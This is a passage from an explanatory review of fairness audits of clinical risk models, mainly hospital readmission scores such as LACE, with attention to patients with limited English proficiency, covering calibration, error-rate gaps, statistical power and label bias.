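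The first is that risk really is more evenly spread among the patients with LEP. Fewer of them have an illness that makes a return likely, and everyone with a 40% risk gets a call. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this the problem of infra-marginality. In their view, fairness depends on whether people at equal risk face the same threshold. An error rate also depends on how many people are far above or below that threshold, so it can differ between groups even when the hospital applies the same threshold to everyone.

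The second explanation is that 100 more of the patients with LEP have a 40% risk, but their records lack the diagnoses that would show it. The model cannot tell them apart from 800 patients at 10%, so it gives all 900 the average, 13.3%. Those 100 patients have good reason to complain, but calibration and positive predictive value would not reveal the problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that discriminates similarly by scoring loan applicants on postcode alone. The scores can be calibrated even though the bank denies loans to reliable borrowers in poor areas. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that people in groups whose outcomes are harder to predict get less extreme scores. They are then less likely to be chosen when help goes to the highest scorers. Inpatients with LEP more often have no previous diagnoses on file, so this explanation deserves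 serious attention.

In *Designing equitable algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give an example of the first explanation. They estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 people in an American health survey and supposed that doctors would screen anyone with a risk above 1.5%. The false negative rate was 1.7% for White patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients, mainly because more Asian patients had risks well above the threshold. Making both rates 0.7% would require different thresholds for the two groups. Doctors would then screen some White patients who were unlikely to benefit and skip some Asian patients who would probably benefit.

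The example is a good argument against equalising error rates automatically, but it is a weaker one for readmission. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues treat the estimated risks as accurate for each group, which a hospital cannot assume when one group's records are less complete. Their example also sets no limit on how many people can be screened, whereas hospitals can usually make only a fixed number of follow-up calls.

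Equal error rates can be misleading too. Corbett-Davies and Goel used the COMPAS data to build their own model, which had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They could lower it to the rate for White defendants by discarding information about Black defendants until the model's AUC for them was 0.57, barely better than guessing. The defendants above the threshold were then no longer the riskiest ones.

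Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose health differs. They suggest that auditors also give more weight to patients whose recorded characteristics are common among, say, patients with LEP, and recalculate the error rate. If the result matches the actual rate for patients with LEP, differences in recorded characteristics can explain the gap.

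Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitted model can also pass this check. Missing diagnoses can make the check misleading too. Suppose they explain the whole gap in the table above. If an auditor reweighted the English speakers so that only one in ten was flagged, their false negative rate would rise from 50% to 69%. The gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to about 6, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that most of it was harmless. To separate the two explanations, the hospital would need better information about some patients, such as new medical histories taken with an interpreter.

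### Why equal AUCs can hide a gap

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. When an auditor calculates it separately for each group, the AUC for patients with LEP shows how well the model ranks them against each other, but not whether all their scores are too low. Suppose language barriers caused every patient with LEP to lose one LACE point for an unrecorded illness. Their order would not change, so neither would their AUC. But every patient with LEP who should have scored 10 would score 9 and miss the threshold.

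In *meval*, a paper presenting software for this kind of audit, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) found a similar pattern in a chest X-ray model tested on 1,757 images. The model's AUC for identifying X-rays with no disease did not differ significantly between racial groups, but at a single threshold, the share of abnormal X-rays it wrongly labelled as clear did. Corbett-Davies and Goel's COMPAS model had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for White defendants, despite the large difference in false positive rates.

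An audit should therefore report error rates at the threshold the hospital uses, but AUC is still useful. In the hypothetical example above, the AUC would be 0.68 for English speakers and 0.59 for patients with LEP, which would at least prompt someone to ask why the model ranked risk less accurately among patients with LEP.

### How many patients does an audit need?

The false negative rate depends only on patients who returned, so an audit of a large hospital may rest on very few people. If *n* patients in a group returned, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

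1.96 × √(FNR × (1 − FNR) / *n*)

With 50 returning patients with LEP and a false negative rate of 50%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 36% to 64%. The last column below shows how many patients with LEP a hospital would need to discharge if 15% of them returned.

| Returning patients with LEP | Margin on a false negative rate of 50% | Discharged patients with LEP |
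|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 points | 167 |
| 50 | 14 points | 333 |
| 100 | 10 points | 667 |
| 200 | 7 points | 1,333 |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 6,667 |

Suppose the model misses 40% of returning English speakers and 50% of returning patients with LEP. Even with a very large number of English speakers, the hospital would need about 190 returning patients with LEP to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which means about 1,270 discharges of patients with LEP. Barwise and colleagues found 1,027 patients with LEP in three years of Mayo Clinic discharges, so an audit there would need nearly four years of data, even with all languages combined.

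The simple formula fails in very small groups. If five patients returned and the model missed all five, the formula gives a false negative rate of 100% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for error rates, gives a more sensible range of 57% to 100%. Another common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the same patients. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable for extremely small groups. It would not help here, because every new sample would also consist entirely of missed patients.

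Measures of calibration have a related problem. The most common one, expected calibration error, sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and averages the differences between predicted and actual return rates. Sutariya and Petersen point out that small groups tend to look worse on this measure even when the model is equally well calibrated for everyone. For instance, if a band contains ten patients with a predicted risk of 15%, the actual return rate can be 10% or 20% but not 15%, so the measured error in that band is at least five points however good the model is.

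### Checking many groups at once

A model may work reasonably well for patients with LEP and for patients on Medicaid but badly for patients in both groups. Checking such combinations quickly leaves few patients in each group. Five languages other than English, four types of insurance, two sexes and four age bands make 160 groups. Barwise and colleagues' 1,027 patients would average about six per group, of whom about one would return.

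More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If a hospital runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level and no real gaps exist, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all other patients and applies the Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests rises. The correction also makes real gaps harder to find. With 20 tests, a hospital would need almost twice as many patients to have the same chance of detecting a given gap. Sutariya and Petersen also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results.

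The largest gap is not necessarily the best place to start, because it may be poorly estimated. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two types of clinical model across subgroups and found the largest performance difference in a subgroup whose estimate was very uncertain.

KAISEN, an audit method developed by Roy and colleagues, reports how large a gap would have to be for the audit to detect it. They tested it on 16 prediction tasks, including 30-day readmission, with 12,000 synthetic patients for each. The team wrote the program that generated the patients and built inequality into it, so the results show how the audit behaves but are not evidence about gaps in real hospitals.

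The method divides patients by characteristics such as language, income and insurance. For each characteristic, it finds the largest difference between any two groups in either the false negative or false positive rate. It then shuffles the group labels 5,000 times among patients with the same outcome, to estimate how often chance alone produces a gap that large, and corrects for the number of tests. It also calculates the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest gap that the audit would have an 80% chance of finding. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 16 tasks.

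| Characteristic | Largest gap | Patients with the outcome in the smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Tasks with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 14 points | 80 | 20 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 points | 3 | 102 points | Not tested |

An audit that reported only statistical significance would appear to clear the model of unfairness by age, even though it had little chance of detecting an 11-point gap. For race and insurance combined, the minimum detectable effect exceeds the largest possible gap. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum detectable effect beside every measured gap, which hospitals could easily do.

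The paper's calculation of the minimum detectable effect is probably too pessimistic. The language gap was smaller than its minimum detectable effect, yet it was significant in all 16 tasks. One likely reason is that the calculation counts only patients who had the outcome, while the measured gap can also be a difference in false positive rates, which are calculated from many more people. The formula also treats both groups as the size of the smaller one. A hospital that cares most about missed patients would do better to calculate the minimum detectable effect for the false negative rate alone. With 50 returning patients with LEP, a false negative rate near 50% and many more English speakers, it would be about 20 percentage points.

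### What recorded returns cannot reveal

All five criteria count a patient as having returned only if the hospital recorded a return, so they cannot detect label bias. In the earlier example of insured and uninsured patients, suppose a model flags half of the recorded returns in each group and none of the patients who needed care but stayed away. Its measured sensitivity is the same in both groups, but it misses a larger share of the patients who needed care in whichever group stayed away more often.

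| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded returns | 180 | 120 |
| Recorded returns flagged | 90 | 60 |
| False negative rate in the audit | 50% | 50% |
| Patients who needed the hospital | 200 | 200 |
| Share of those patients missed | 55% | 70% |

The model passes the audit for equal opportunity, although it misses far more of the uninsured patients who needed care. Chouldechova raises the same concern about crime. She cites figures showing that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some defendants in the COMPAS data probably reoffended without being caught. If the chance of being caught differs by race, comparisons of error rates could be misleading.

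More data of the same kind would not help because, as Pfohl and colleagues explain, detecting this kind of bias from the observed data requires knowing something about how it arose. Hardt and colleagues prove that any test using only scores, groups and outcomes has a related limit, because two situations can produce identical statistics even though most people would consider only one of them fair.

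The missing information has to come from other sources. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the cost model by comparing its scores with direct signs of illness. For readmission, a hospital could look for deaths at home and returns to other hospitals. It could also phone a random sample of patients a month after discharge, using interpreters when needed, and ask whether they had become ill and stayed at home.

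## What have audits of working and research models found?

Audits of readmission models usually find gaps between groups, but they do not always disadvantage poorer or Black patients. In the largest audit, the models were more likely to miss returning patients who were White or lived in better-off areas. Few audits compare patients by language. Most of those concern deaths in intensive care, and the main ones all use records from the same Boston hospital.

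The 2022 checklist by Wang and colleagues could not show how large any gap was. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), co-written by three members of that team, measured the gaps.

### Ten million discharges in Maryland and Florida

The study covers 1.9 million adult discharges in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida between 2016 and 2019. The state databases link a patient's stays at different hospitals, so readmissions to a different hospital in the same state are counted. The team compared Black patients with White patients, and patients from areas in the lowest quarter of their state by household income with everyone else. "Low income" therefore refers to the patient's neighbourhood, not the patient's own income.

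The researchers tested LACE at its usual threshold of 10. The databases had no blood results, so they used a HOSPITAL score without haemoglobin and sodium and lowered its threshold to 5. They also applied the patient-level part of Medicare's hospital-wide readmission measure, which uses age and more than 100 other variables, to general medical patients. They ran it with its published weights and again after retraining it on half of the local data. For the Medicare model, they chose the threshold that minimised the sum of the false negative and false positive rates. That threshold flags more than a third of patients, far more than most hospitals could call.

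In each pair of percentages below, the group that is usually better off comes first.

| Model and state | False negative rate: White, Black | False positive rate: White, Black | False negative rate: other areas, low-income areas | False positive rate: other areas, low-income areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72, 63 | 11, 16 | 71, 65 | 11, 15 |
| LACE, Florida | 71, 60 | 12, 18 | 70, 64 | 12, 16 |
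| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75, 69 | 10, 12 | 75, 69 | 10, 12 |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71, 59 | 12, 14 | 71, 64 | 11, 14 |
| Medicare, published weights, Maryland | 34, 24 | 43, 54 | 32, 26 | 45, 51 |
| Medicare, published weights, Florida | 47, 28 | 34, 47 | 44, 38 | 35, 40 |
| Medicare, retrained, Maryland | 31, 26 | 31, 35 | 30, 27 | 31, 35 |
| Medicare, retrained, Florida | 41, 28 | 30, 38 | 40, 35 | 31, 34 |

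In both Maryland and Florida, every model missed a larger share of returning patients who were White or from better-off areas, and raised more false alarms about patients who were Black or from low-income areas. Retraining the Medicare model on local data cut the racial gap in false negative rates from 10 percentage points to 5 in Maryland and from 18 to 13 in Florida.

The researchers reject the interpretation that the models neglect richer patients, even though a missed patient gets no follow-up call. Black patients and patients from low-income areas had more chronic illness, longer stays and higher readmission rates, so they seem unlikely to be getting more help than they need. The researchers suggest that the errors partly reflect how people use hospitals. White and better-off patients may come back for problems that did not put them at high risk, and those returns are hard to predict.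 Black and poorer patients may put off care, so some of the false positives could be people who needed the hospital but stayed away. If so, a hospital that cut their follow-up because of the high false positive rate would be taking help from sicker patients.

The team also point out that Black patients more often went to major teaching hospitals. If those hospitals are good at preventing readmissions, a high-risk patient could get good care and avoid readmission, and the audit would count the correct warning as a false alarm.

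These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them because it had no direct measure of patients' health, such as the blood pressure and kidney results that Obermeyer and colleagues used. Much of the pattern also follows from arithmetic. The table below applies the study's rates for LACE in Maryland to 1,000 discharges from each group.

| | Low-income areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
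| Returned within 30 days | 127 | 106 |
| Returned but not flagged | 83 | 75 |
| False negative rate | 65% | 71% |
| Flagged | 175 | 129 |
| Flagged but did not return | 131 | 98 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 11% |
| Return rate among flagged patients | 25% | 24% |
| Return rate among unflagged patients | 10.1% | 8.6% |

Patients from low-income areas tend to have higher LACE scores, so more of them reach the threshold, whether or not they later return. This lowers their false negative rate and raises their false positive rate. Despite the lower false negative rate, LACE missed more returns per 1,000 discharges among these patients than among other patients (83 against 75), because more of them came back.

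The bottom two rows are more useful for judging fairness. Low-income patients returned more often than other patients, both among those LACE flagged and among those it did not, which suggests that the flag, if anything, understates their risk. The racial comparison in Florida looks similar. The study's figures imply that about 32% of flagged Black patients returned, compared with 27% of flagged White patients, and that the rates among unflagged patients were about 13% and 12%. These differences don't prove that LACE underestimates risk at any given score, because one group may have higher scores than the other within the flagged band. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the models favour Black and low-income patients.

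In the same figures, flagged patients from low-income areas returned at a rate no lower than other flagged patients. A lower rate might be expected if, in line with the researchers' suggestion about unmet need, many of them had needed the hospital and stayed away. They could still have been so much sicker than the others that their return rate should have been higher, and only better health data could settle that.

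The gaps varied a lot between hospitals, especially in Florida. They were smaller at hospitals with more Black patients, and for LACE and HOSPITAL they reversed at Florida hospitals where more than half of the patients were Black. Equal error rates do not necessarily mean that patients do well. At Maryland hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, both Black and White patients returned more often than the state average. The researchers note that these hospitals were in areas with few resources.

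### How reliable are the study's figures?

The error rates are sound, since they come from millions of discharges and agree with the flagging rates the study reports separately. The study's evidence on calibration is much weaker.

The paper's Hosmer-Lemeshow test results don't support its claim that all the models fitted the data excellently. The test compares predicted and actual return rates across bands of risk, and a small P value means that they differ by more than chance would explain. Every P value in the study is below .001, which signals misfit. With samples this large, even a trivial misfit would produce such a value, so the test cannot show whether the problem is serious.

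The other measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a return counts as 1 and no return as 0. In this study, the overall Brier score equals the overall error rate for every model in both states (for example, 0.19 for LACE and 0.17 for HOSPITAL in Maryland). That happens when the calculation uses a yes-or-no flag in place of a probability. The scores therefore measure how often each flag was wrong and provide little information about calibration. HOSPITAL scored best mainly because it raised few false alarms. A rule that flagged nobody in Maryland would have been wrong for only 11% of discharges, a lower error rate than any model's.

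The paper's P value of .41 for the racial gap in LACE's false negative rate in Maryland is also hard to believe. It would mean that chance could easily explain the gap, but the comparison covers nearly 200,000 readmissions, too many for chance to plausibly produce a gap of nine or ten points.

The study did not compare patients by language. Its error rates by race also exclude 1.6 million Florida discharges of patients in other racial and ethnic groups. Florida has a large Hispanic population, so the excluded patients probably include many of the state's patients with limited English proficiency (LEP).

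### Do audits of other models agree?

The closest match to this topic is an audit of a model in everyday use at UC Davis Health in California. The model predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months, rather than returns after a particular discharge. Care managers review patients who score 60 or more and decide with each patient's primary care doctor whom to contact. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) checked the model's predictions for 114,311 patients in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*. They grouped neighbourhoods by the Healthy Places Index, a Californian measure of living conditions.

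The table gives their results for unplanned hospital stays. The share of patients flagged is worked out from the other figures.

| Group | Hospitalised within a year | Flagged | False negative rate | Hospitalised, among flagged patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least healthy quarter of neighbourhoods | 6.9% | 12.3% | 54% | 26% |
| Healthiest quarter | 3.0% | 4.5% | 73% | 18% |
| White | 4.4% | 8.6% | 61% | 20% |
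| Black | 8.9% | 13.5% | 49% | 34% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 6.9% | 65% | 25% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 5.3% | 70% | 21% |

As in Maryland and Florida, the model missed a smaller share of patients in the worst-off neighbourhoods than elsewhere. Yet it also underestimated their risk, since their odds of going into hospital were roughly 19% higher than those of people in the healthiest neighbourhoods with the same score. The false negative rate was low because these patients had more illness on record, which put many of them over the threshold even though their scores were still too low.

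The results for Hispanic patients are more troubling because the measures all point the same way. Hispanic patients were hospitalized slightly more often than White patients, but the model flagged fewer of them. Those it flagged were at higher risk than flagged White patients, so Hispanic patients in effect had to meet a stricter standard. Among patients who had emergency visits, the model missed 60% of Hispanic patients and 51% of White patients, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

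Gupta and colleagues describe the hospitalisation predictions for Black and Hispanic patients as slightly better calibrated than those for White patients. The developers had trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without a hospital stay or emergency visit, so it overestimated everyone's risk. It overestimated Black and Hispanic patients' risk by less, which put their predictions closer to their actual risk. This difference matters when a hospital ranks patients for a limited number of places, because Black and Hispanic patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

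UC Davis did not audit the model by language. Its results for Hispanic and Asian patients suggest that such an audit would be worthwhile, but ethnicity is only a rough guide to language. UC Davis also excluded 31,470 people with missing information, more than a fifth of the original sample.

A study of home care found a similar pattern by neighbourhood, though with less certainty. In *Fairness gaps in Machine learning models*, Davoudi, Chae and colleagues (2024) predicted hospital stays and emergency visits among people with heart failure who were getting care at home, using 12,189 episodes from 2015 to 2017. They grouped patients by the combination of ethnicity, sex and neighbourhood deprivation. Among patients who later had a hospital stay or emergency visit, the models identified 82.5% of Hispanic men in more deprived areas and 64.4% of women of "other" ethnicity in less deprived areas,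 the group with the worst result.

These are the highest and lowest results among many small groups, so chance alone would produce some gap between them. The study's summary gives no group sizes or confidence intervals. The share of patients flagged differed by 69% between the highest and lowest groups, an even larger difference than in the share identified, but that is not a sign of unfairness if the groups needed care at different rates.

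In *Disparities in Hospital Readmissions and Lack of Fairness*, Shih, Wojtusiak and Durbha trained several readmission models on 1.95 million hospital stays in New York State in 2016. The AUC was 0.72 for Hispanic patients, 0.74 for Asian patients and 0.68 for White patients. The researchers conclude that the models passed on existing disparities without adding to them. But their summary does not report error rates at a threshold, so it does not show which patients a hospital would miss. Most of the models were badly calibrated, and one of the two exceptions never predicted a risk above 40%. The researchers call the models practically unusable.

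The MIMIC-IV model in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* had the smallest gaps between groups. In a test on 62,285 admissions to one Boston hospital, its false negative rate was 38.6% for White patients, 38.7% for Black patients and 39.5% for Hispanic patients. By insurance, it was 40.5% for Medicaid, 38.7% for private insurance and 38.3% for Medicare. If about 18% of each group returned, as in the whole sample, the difference between Medicaid and Medicare could be due to chance.

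The paper reports that all 16 groups passed its fairness test, but the author set generous limits. A model could miss 40% of returning patients in one group and 50% in another and still pass. The paper also attributes the AUC gap between Medicaid patients (0.678) and the "other" insurance category (0.708) to differences in patient complexity, but doesn't test that explanation. The results are still reassuring for this hospital, and they don't contradict the Maryland and Florida study, which found that gaps varied widely between hospitals.

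### Why does one audit point the other way?

A model at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals predicts death within six months so that staff can offer palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms and help patients plan. Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, tested it on 58,464 hospital stays from 2017. The share of deaths it missed was 4.9 percentage points higher among Black patients than among White patients (95% interval 2.3 to 7.8), and its false positive rate was 6.0 points lower for Black patients. The researchers found a similar pattern for Hispanic patients, patients with Medicaid or no recorded insurance, and people in poorer areas.

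The researchers think age may explain why the model was more likely to miss Black patients who were dying. Age was one of the strongest influences on the prediction, and Black patients at these hospitals were younger on average than White patients. A younger patient needs more signs of illness to reach the threshold, so the model is more likely to miss younger people who are dying. Overall accuracy was 5.1 points higher for Black patients, because most patients survive and the model raised fewer false alarms about Black patients. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would therefore have overlooked the higher rate of missed deaths among Black patients.

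The results of the Penn audit and the Maryland and Florida study can be reconciled, because in each the group with lower scores had the higher false negative rate. LACE gives no points for age but gives them for long stays, chronic illness and emergency visits, which raise the scores of many disadvantaged patients. The Penn model gives weight to age, which lowers these patients' scores. Which group has the higher false negative rate can therefore depend on the inputs a developer chose, so a hospital cannot assume that an audit of one model applies to another, even for the same patients.

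Incomplete records may also make models less accurate for poorer patients. *Assessing socioeconomic bias in machine learning algorithms in health care* tested a model on children with asthma. The model's average error was 1.35 times as high for the poorest quarter of children as for the rest. Asthma severity was missing from the records of 41% of poorer children and 24% of better-off children, and poorer children were slightly more likely to have undiagnosed asthma. The study was small and took place at one site, but it measured the gaps in both errors and records, which few audits do.

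### What do audits by language show?

*Auditing ICU Readmission Rates in an Clinical Database* (Raza, 2023) is a rare audit of a readmission model by patients' language, but its results are too inconsistent to rely on. It used data from about 6,500 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, and trained a neural network to predict readmission within 30 days.

| | English speakers | Non-English speakers |
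|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 67% | 33% |
| Flagged | 37% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 34% | 16% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 7% |

The text says that non-English speakers had a higher false positive rate than English speakers, but the table shows a rate less than half as high. The table does not fit the study's description of its data either. If a share *p* of English speakers returned, the share flagged should be:

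0.90*p* + 0.34(1 − *p*) = 0.37

This gives a *p* of about 5%, although Raza says half the patients in the sample returned. On these figures, only about 13% of the flagged English speakers returned, but the paper reports that 87% of all flagged patients did.

The non-English group is also surprisingly large. In another study of MIMIC-III, described below, only about 11% of patients spoke a language other than English. Raza may have counted patients with no recorded language as non-English speakers. If so, the group would mix patients who speak other languages with patients who were too ill to be asked. The model may have missed slightly fewer non-English speakers, as the table shows, but Raza's study is not good evidence for this.

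The other audits by language examined models that predict death. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Social Determinants among Performances of Mortality Prediction with Machine Learning*, studied 5,783 intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They trained 16 types of model to predict death in hospital from the patient's age and two standard scores of how ill the patient was. The AUC was lower for Spanish speakers than for the whole test group in 15 of the 16 models, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. For logistic regression, it was 0.78 for the whole group and about 0.46 for Spanish speakers, slightly worse than guessing.

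This result is uncertain because the test group included only 39 Spanish speakers. About 13% of the Spanish speakers in the full sample died, so the test group probably included about five deaths. With five deaths and 34 survivors, each death accounts for a fifth of the pairs used to calculate the AUC, so one unusual patient could move it by as much as 0.2. The 16 models' results are not independent, because they all used the same inputs and the same 39 people. Among the 160 patients who spoke other languages, most models had an AUC about 0.08 lower than for the whole group, but only one of those differences was significant.

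Larger studies have found a smaller gap. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives a total score from 0 to 24 for how badly six organ systems are failing. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating Prognostic Bias of Critical Illness Severity Scores* that its AUC for predicting death in hospital was 0.726 for patients whose main language was not English and 0.783 for English speakers. The first group also died 1.38 times as often as the score predicted.

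In *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups*, Ellen, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the updated score on 64,015 intensive care patients. The AUC was 0.73 for non-English speakers and 0.77 for English speakers. The difference of 0.04 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.07) was below the 0.05 that the researchers had set as potentially important to patients. Unlike the 2024 study, this one found no clear difference in calibration between the two groups. The studies may disagree because they used different versions of the score and counted different deaths. The 2024 study counted deaths anywhere in the hospital, while the 2026 study counted those in or just after intensive care.

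Age could account for some of the gap. The AUC in the 2026 study fell from 0.85 in adults under 45 to 0.72 in those aged 75 and over, and the comparison by language did not adjust for age. If the non-English speakers were older, the score would have worked less well for them even without a language barrier. Ellen and colleagues also suggest that staff may document patients' conditions differently across a language barrier. This is credible because SOFA uses the Glasgow Coma Scale, which depends partly on whether patients speak sensibly and follow instructions, and staff can misjudge both if they do not share the patient's language. The score also treats a missing test as a normal result, so a patient who got fewer tests would look healthier. Nobody in these studies checked whether either problem affected non-English speakers more.

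The worst predictions were for the 347 patients whose language was unknown. Of these, 23.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of all patients, and their odds of death were about three times what the score predicted. This fits the findings from Mount Sinai and means an audit that excludes such patients will make a model look better than it is.

All of these language results come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and some of the same patients probably appear in more than one study. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores* covers back surgery in Norway. Its models underestimated how much non-native speakers of Norwegian would improve. On a 0-to-100 disability scale, the average error differed between native and non-native speakers by about 3 points after surgery for a slipped disc and about 5 points after surgery for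 a narrowed spinal canal. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models* also compares patients by the language they speak.

None of this shows how well a readmission model works for patients with LEP. Return visits depend less on vital signs than deaths do, and more on what happens after discharge, so language could matter more for a readmission model than for SOFA. But the pooled difference in readmission rates is small, and the difference in model errors might be small too.

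Even weak audits of emergency revisit models by patient language are hard to find. MIMIC-IV cannot fill this gap because it records language only for admitted patients.

An audit of readmissions would be much easier, although *An Integrated Framework* did not include language in its fairness tests. If 9% of the 62,285 admissions in its test involved non-English speakers, as in the SOFA-2 study, about 1,000 of those admissions would have led to a readmission. That is enough to estimate the false negative rate to within about three percentage points, at least for non-English speakers as a group.

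The table compares the main audits. The last column describes how strong each study's evidence is for the gap it reports, not whether the model caused harm.

| Model | Outcome | Groups compared | Direction of gap | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, HOSPITAL and Medicare models, Maryland and Florida | Readmission within 30 days | Race, area income | More White and better-off patients missed; more false alarms for Black and low-income patients | Strong on error rates, weak on causes and calibration |
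| UC Davis model | Hospital stay or emergency visit within a year | Race and ethnicity, neighbourhood | Fewer missed in the worst-off areas, though their risk was underestimated; more Hispanic patients missed | Moderate: large, but one health system |
| Home care models for heart failure | Hospital stay or emergency visit | Ethnicity, sex and deprivation combined | Fewest missed among Hispanic men in deprived areas | Weak: extremes of many small groups |
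| MIMIC-IV model | Readmission within 30 days | Race, age, sex, insurance | Little difference | Moderate: one hospital |
| Penn model | Death within six months | Race and ethnicity, age, insurance, area | More Black, Hispanic, Medicaid and low-income-area patients missed | Moderate, but not a readmission model |
| Intensive care neural network | Readmission within 30 days | Language, insurance, ethnicity, sex | Unclear for language | Very weak: text and table conflict |
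| Sepsis models | Death in hospital | Language, among others | Less accurate for Spanish speakers | Weak: 39 Spanish speakers tested |
| SOFA and SOFA-2 | Death in hospital or intensive care | Language, among others | Less accurate for non-English speakers | Moderate for deaths at one hospital; no evidence on returns |

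## Should a model be given language and social variables?

LACE and HOSPITAL leave out language, income and insurance. Whether a developer should include them to try to correct the gaps that audits find depends largely on what the hospital does with the score. In most studies so far, social variables have added little accuracy, and some can lower the scores of people who need help but avoid the hospital.

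### The case for including them

When groups with the same recorded illness have different risks, a model that ignores the difference will misestimate the risk for both. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show this with diabetes screening, which they treat as worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Their model without race or ethnicity estimated a risk of 1.15% for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, too low for screening, although nearly 2% of such patients have diabetes. It estimated a risk of 1.9% for a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5, when the actual rate was 1.3%. Doctors who followed this model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients even though they would be likely to benefit, and would screen about 9% of White patients even though they would be unlikely to benefit.

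Data on the Toronto heart failure patients suggest how large a similar error could be for language. About 22% of those with limited English proficiency (LEP) returned to the emergency department within 30 days, compared with 15% of the others. Suppose a quarter of a hospital's heart failure patients have LEP and nothing else in the records explains the difference. A model without language would give an average patient a risk of about 17%, whether or not she had LEP. If the hospital called only patients with a risk above 20%, it would not call an average patient with LEP, although a model with language would put her risk at about 22%. The benefit of including language would be much smaller for readmissions in general, because the pooled difference between language groups is small.

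Removing the language field also doesn't prevent a model from inferring a patient's language. Paulus and Kent (2020) warn in *Predictably unequal* that complex models can infer race from other variables. Without the language field, a model may rely on cruder proxies for language, such as ethnicity or address.

Paulus and Kent add that a model without group information mostly reflects the patterns of the majority, so it often works worst for minorities. If a model is poorly calibrated for a group, they suggest adding a term for that group, letting the effects of other variables differ between groups, or building separate models. The second option would suit the Toronto results, where language seemed to matter for heart failure but not for pneumonia. But it would need even more patients with LEP than adding a single term, and most hospitals have too few.

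### The case against

A coefficient for language may reflect a hospital's care rather than its patients. In the New Jersey study by Dacier and colleagues, surgical patients with LEP returned about half as often after discharge from language-serving hospitals as after discharge from others. A model trained at a hospital with few interpreters could assign high risk to patients with LEP, and staff would probably attribute that risk to the patients. If the hospital then hired interpreters, the model would overestimate risk for patients with LEP until someone retrained it. At another hospital that already had good interpreters, it would overestimate their risk from the start.

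Paulus and Kent describe a more dangerous version in intensive care. Suppose a model learns partly from hospitals that treat certain patients less aggressively. It will predict more deaths among similar patients, so doctors may withdraw treatment from them sooner, and the resulting deaths will seem to confirm the predictions.

Social variables can also lower the scores of people who avoid the hospital, much as a lack of past visits does. Insurance did this in the earlier example of patients who feared the bill, and two studies suggest that it happens in practice. *Impact of social determinants of health on improving the LACE index* (Belouali, Bai and colleagues, 2022) added social variables to a model of Maryland discharges. The model predicted fewer readmissions in counties with more uninsured adults and more readmissions in counties with more mental health professionals. Both results would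 make sense if readmission partly measures access to care. But the data omitted returns to hospitals in neighbouring states, which could have distorted the differences between counties.

In the other study, *Social determinants of health and hospital readmissions* (2021), Obuobi, Chua and colleagues found that adding social variables to the HOSPITAL score lowered it for unmarried men with low incomes. They suggest that unmarried men are less likely to see doctors, and cite a survey in which only 61% of men sought care for symptoms they called "unbearable". If that is the reason, the lower score could accurately reflect how often these men return to hospital but understate their need for care.

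Chohlas-Wood and colleagues leave open whether the diabetes model should include race, partly because including it could reinforce beliefs in inherent differences between racial groups. They also show that including race does not correct for a biased outcome measure. They trained another model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, rather than whether a patient had diabetes according to either a blood test or a diagnosis. Although its inputs included race and ethnicity, the model underestimated diabetes in every group, especially in Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. They also describe a proposal by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues that models that have to predict costs as a stand-in for need should use only markers of current health, because past costs and demographic variables mostly reflect access to care once illness is taken into account.

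A developer could apply the same test to readmission by asking whether, among equally ill patients, a variable mainly indicates who needs the hospital or who can get there. Insurance often indicates access. Language is harder to classify, because a patient who misunderstands her instructions due to a language barrier may need the hospital more but also find it harder to seek care.

### Do the patient and the hospital want the same prediction?

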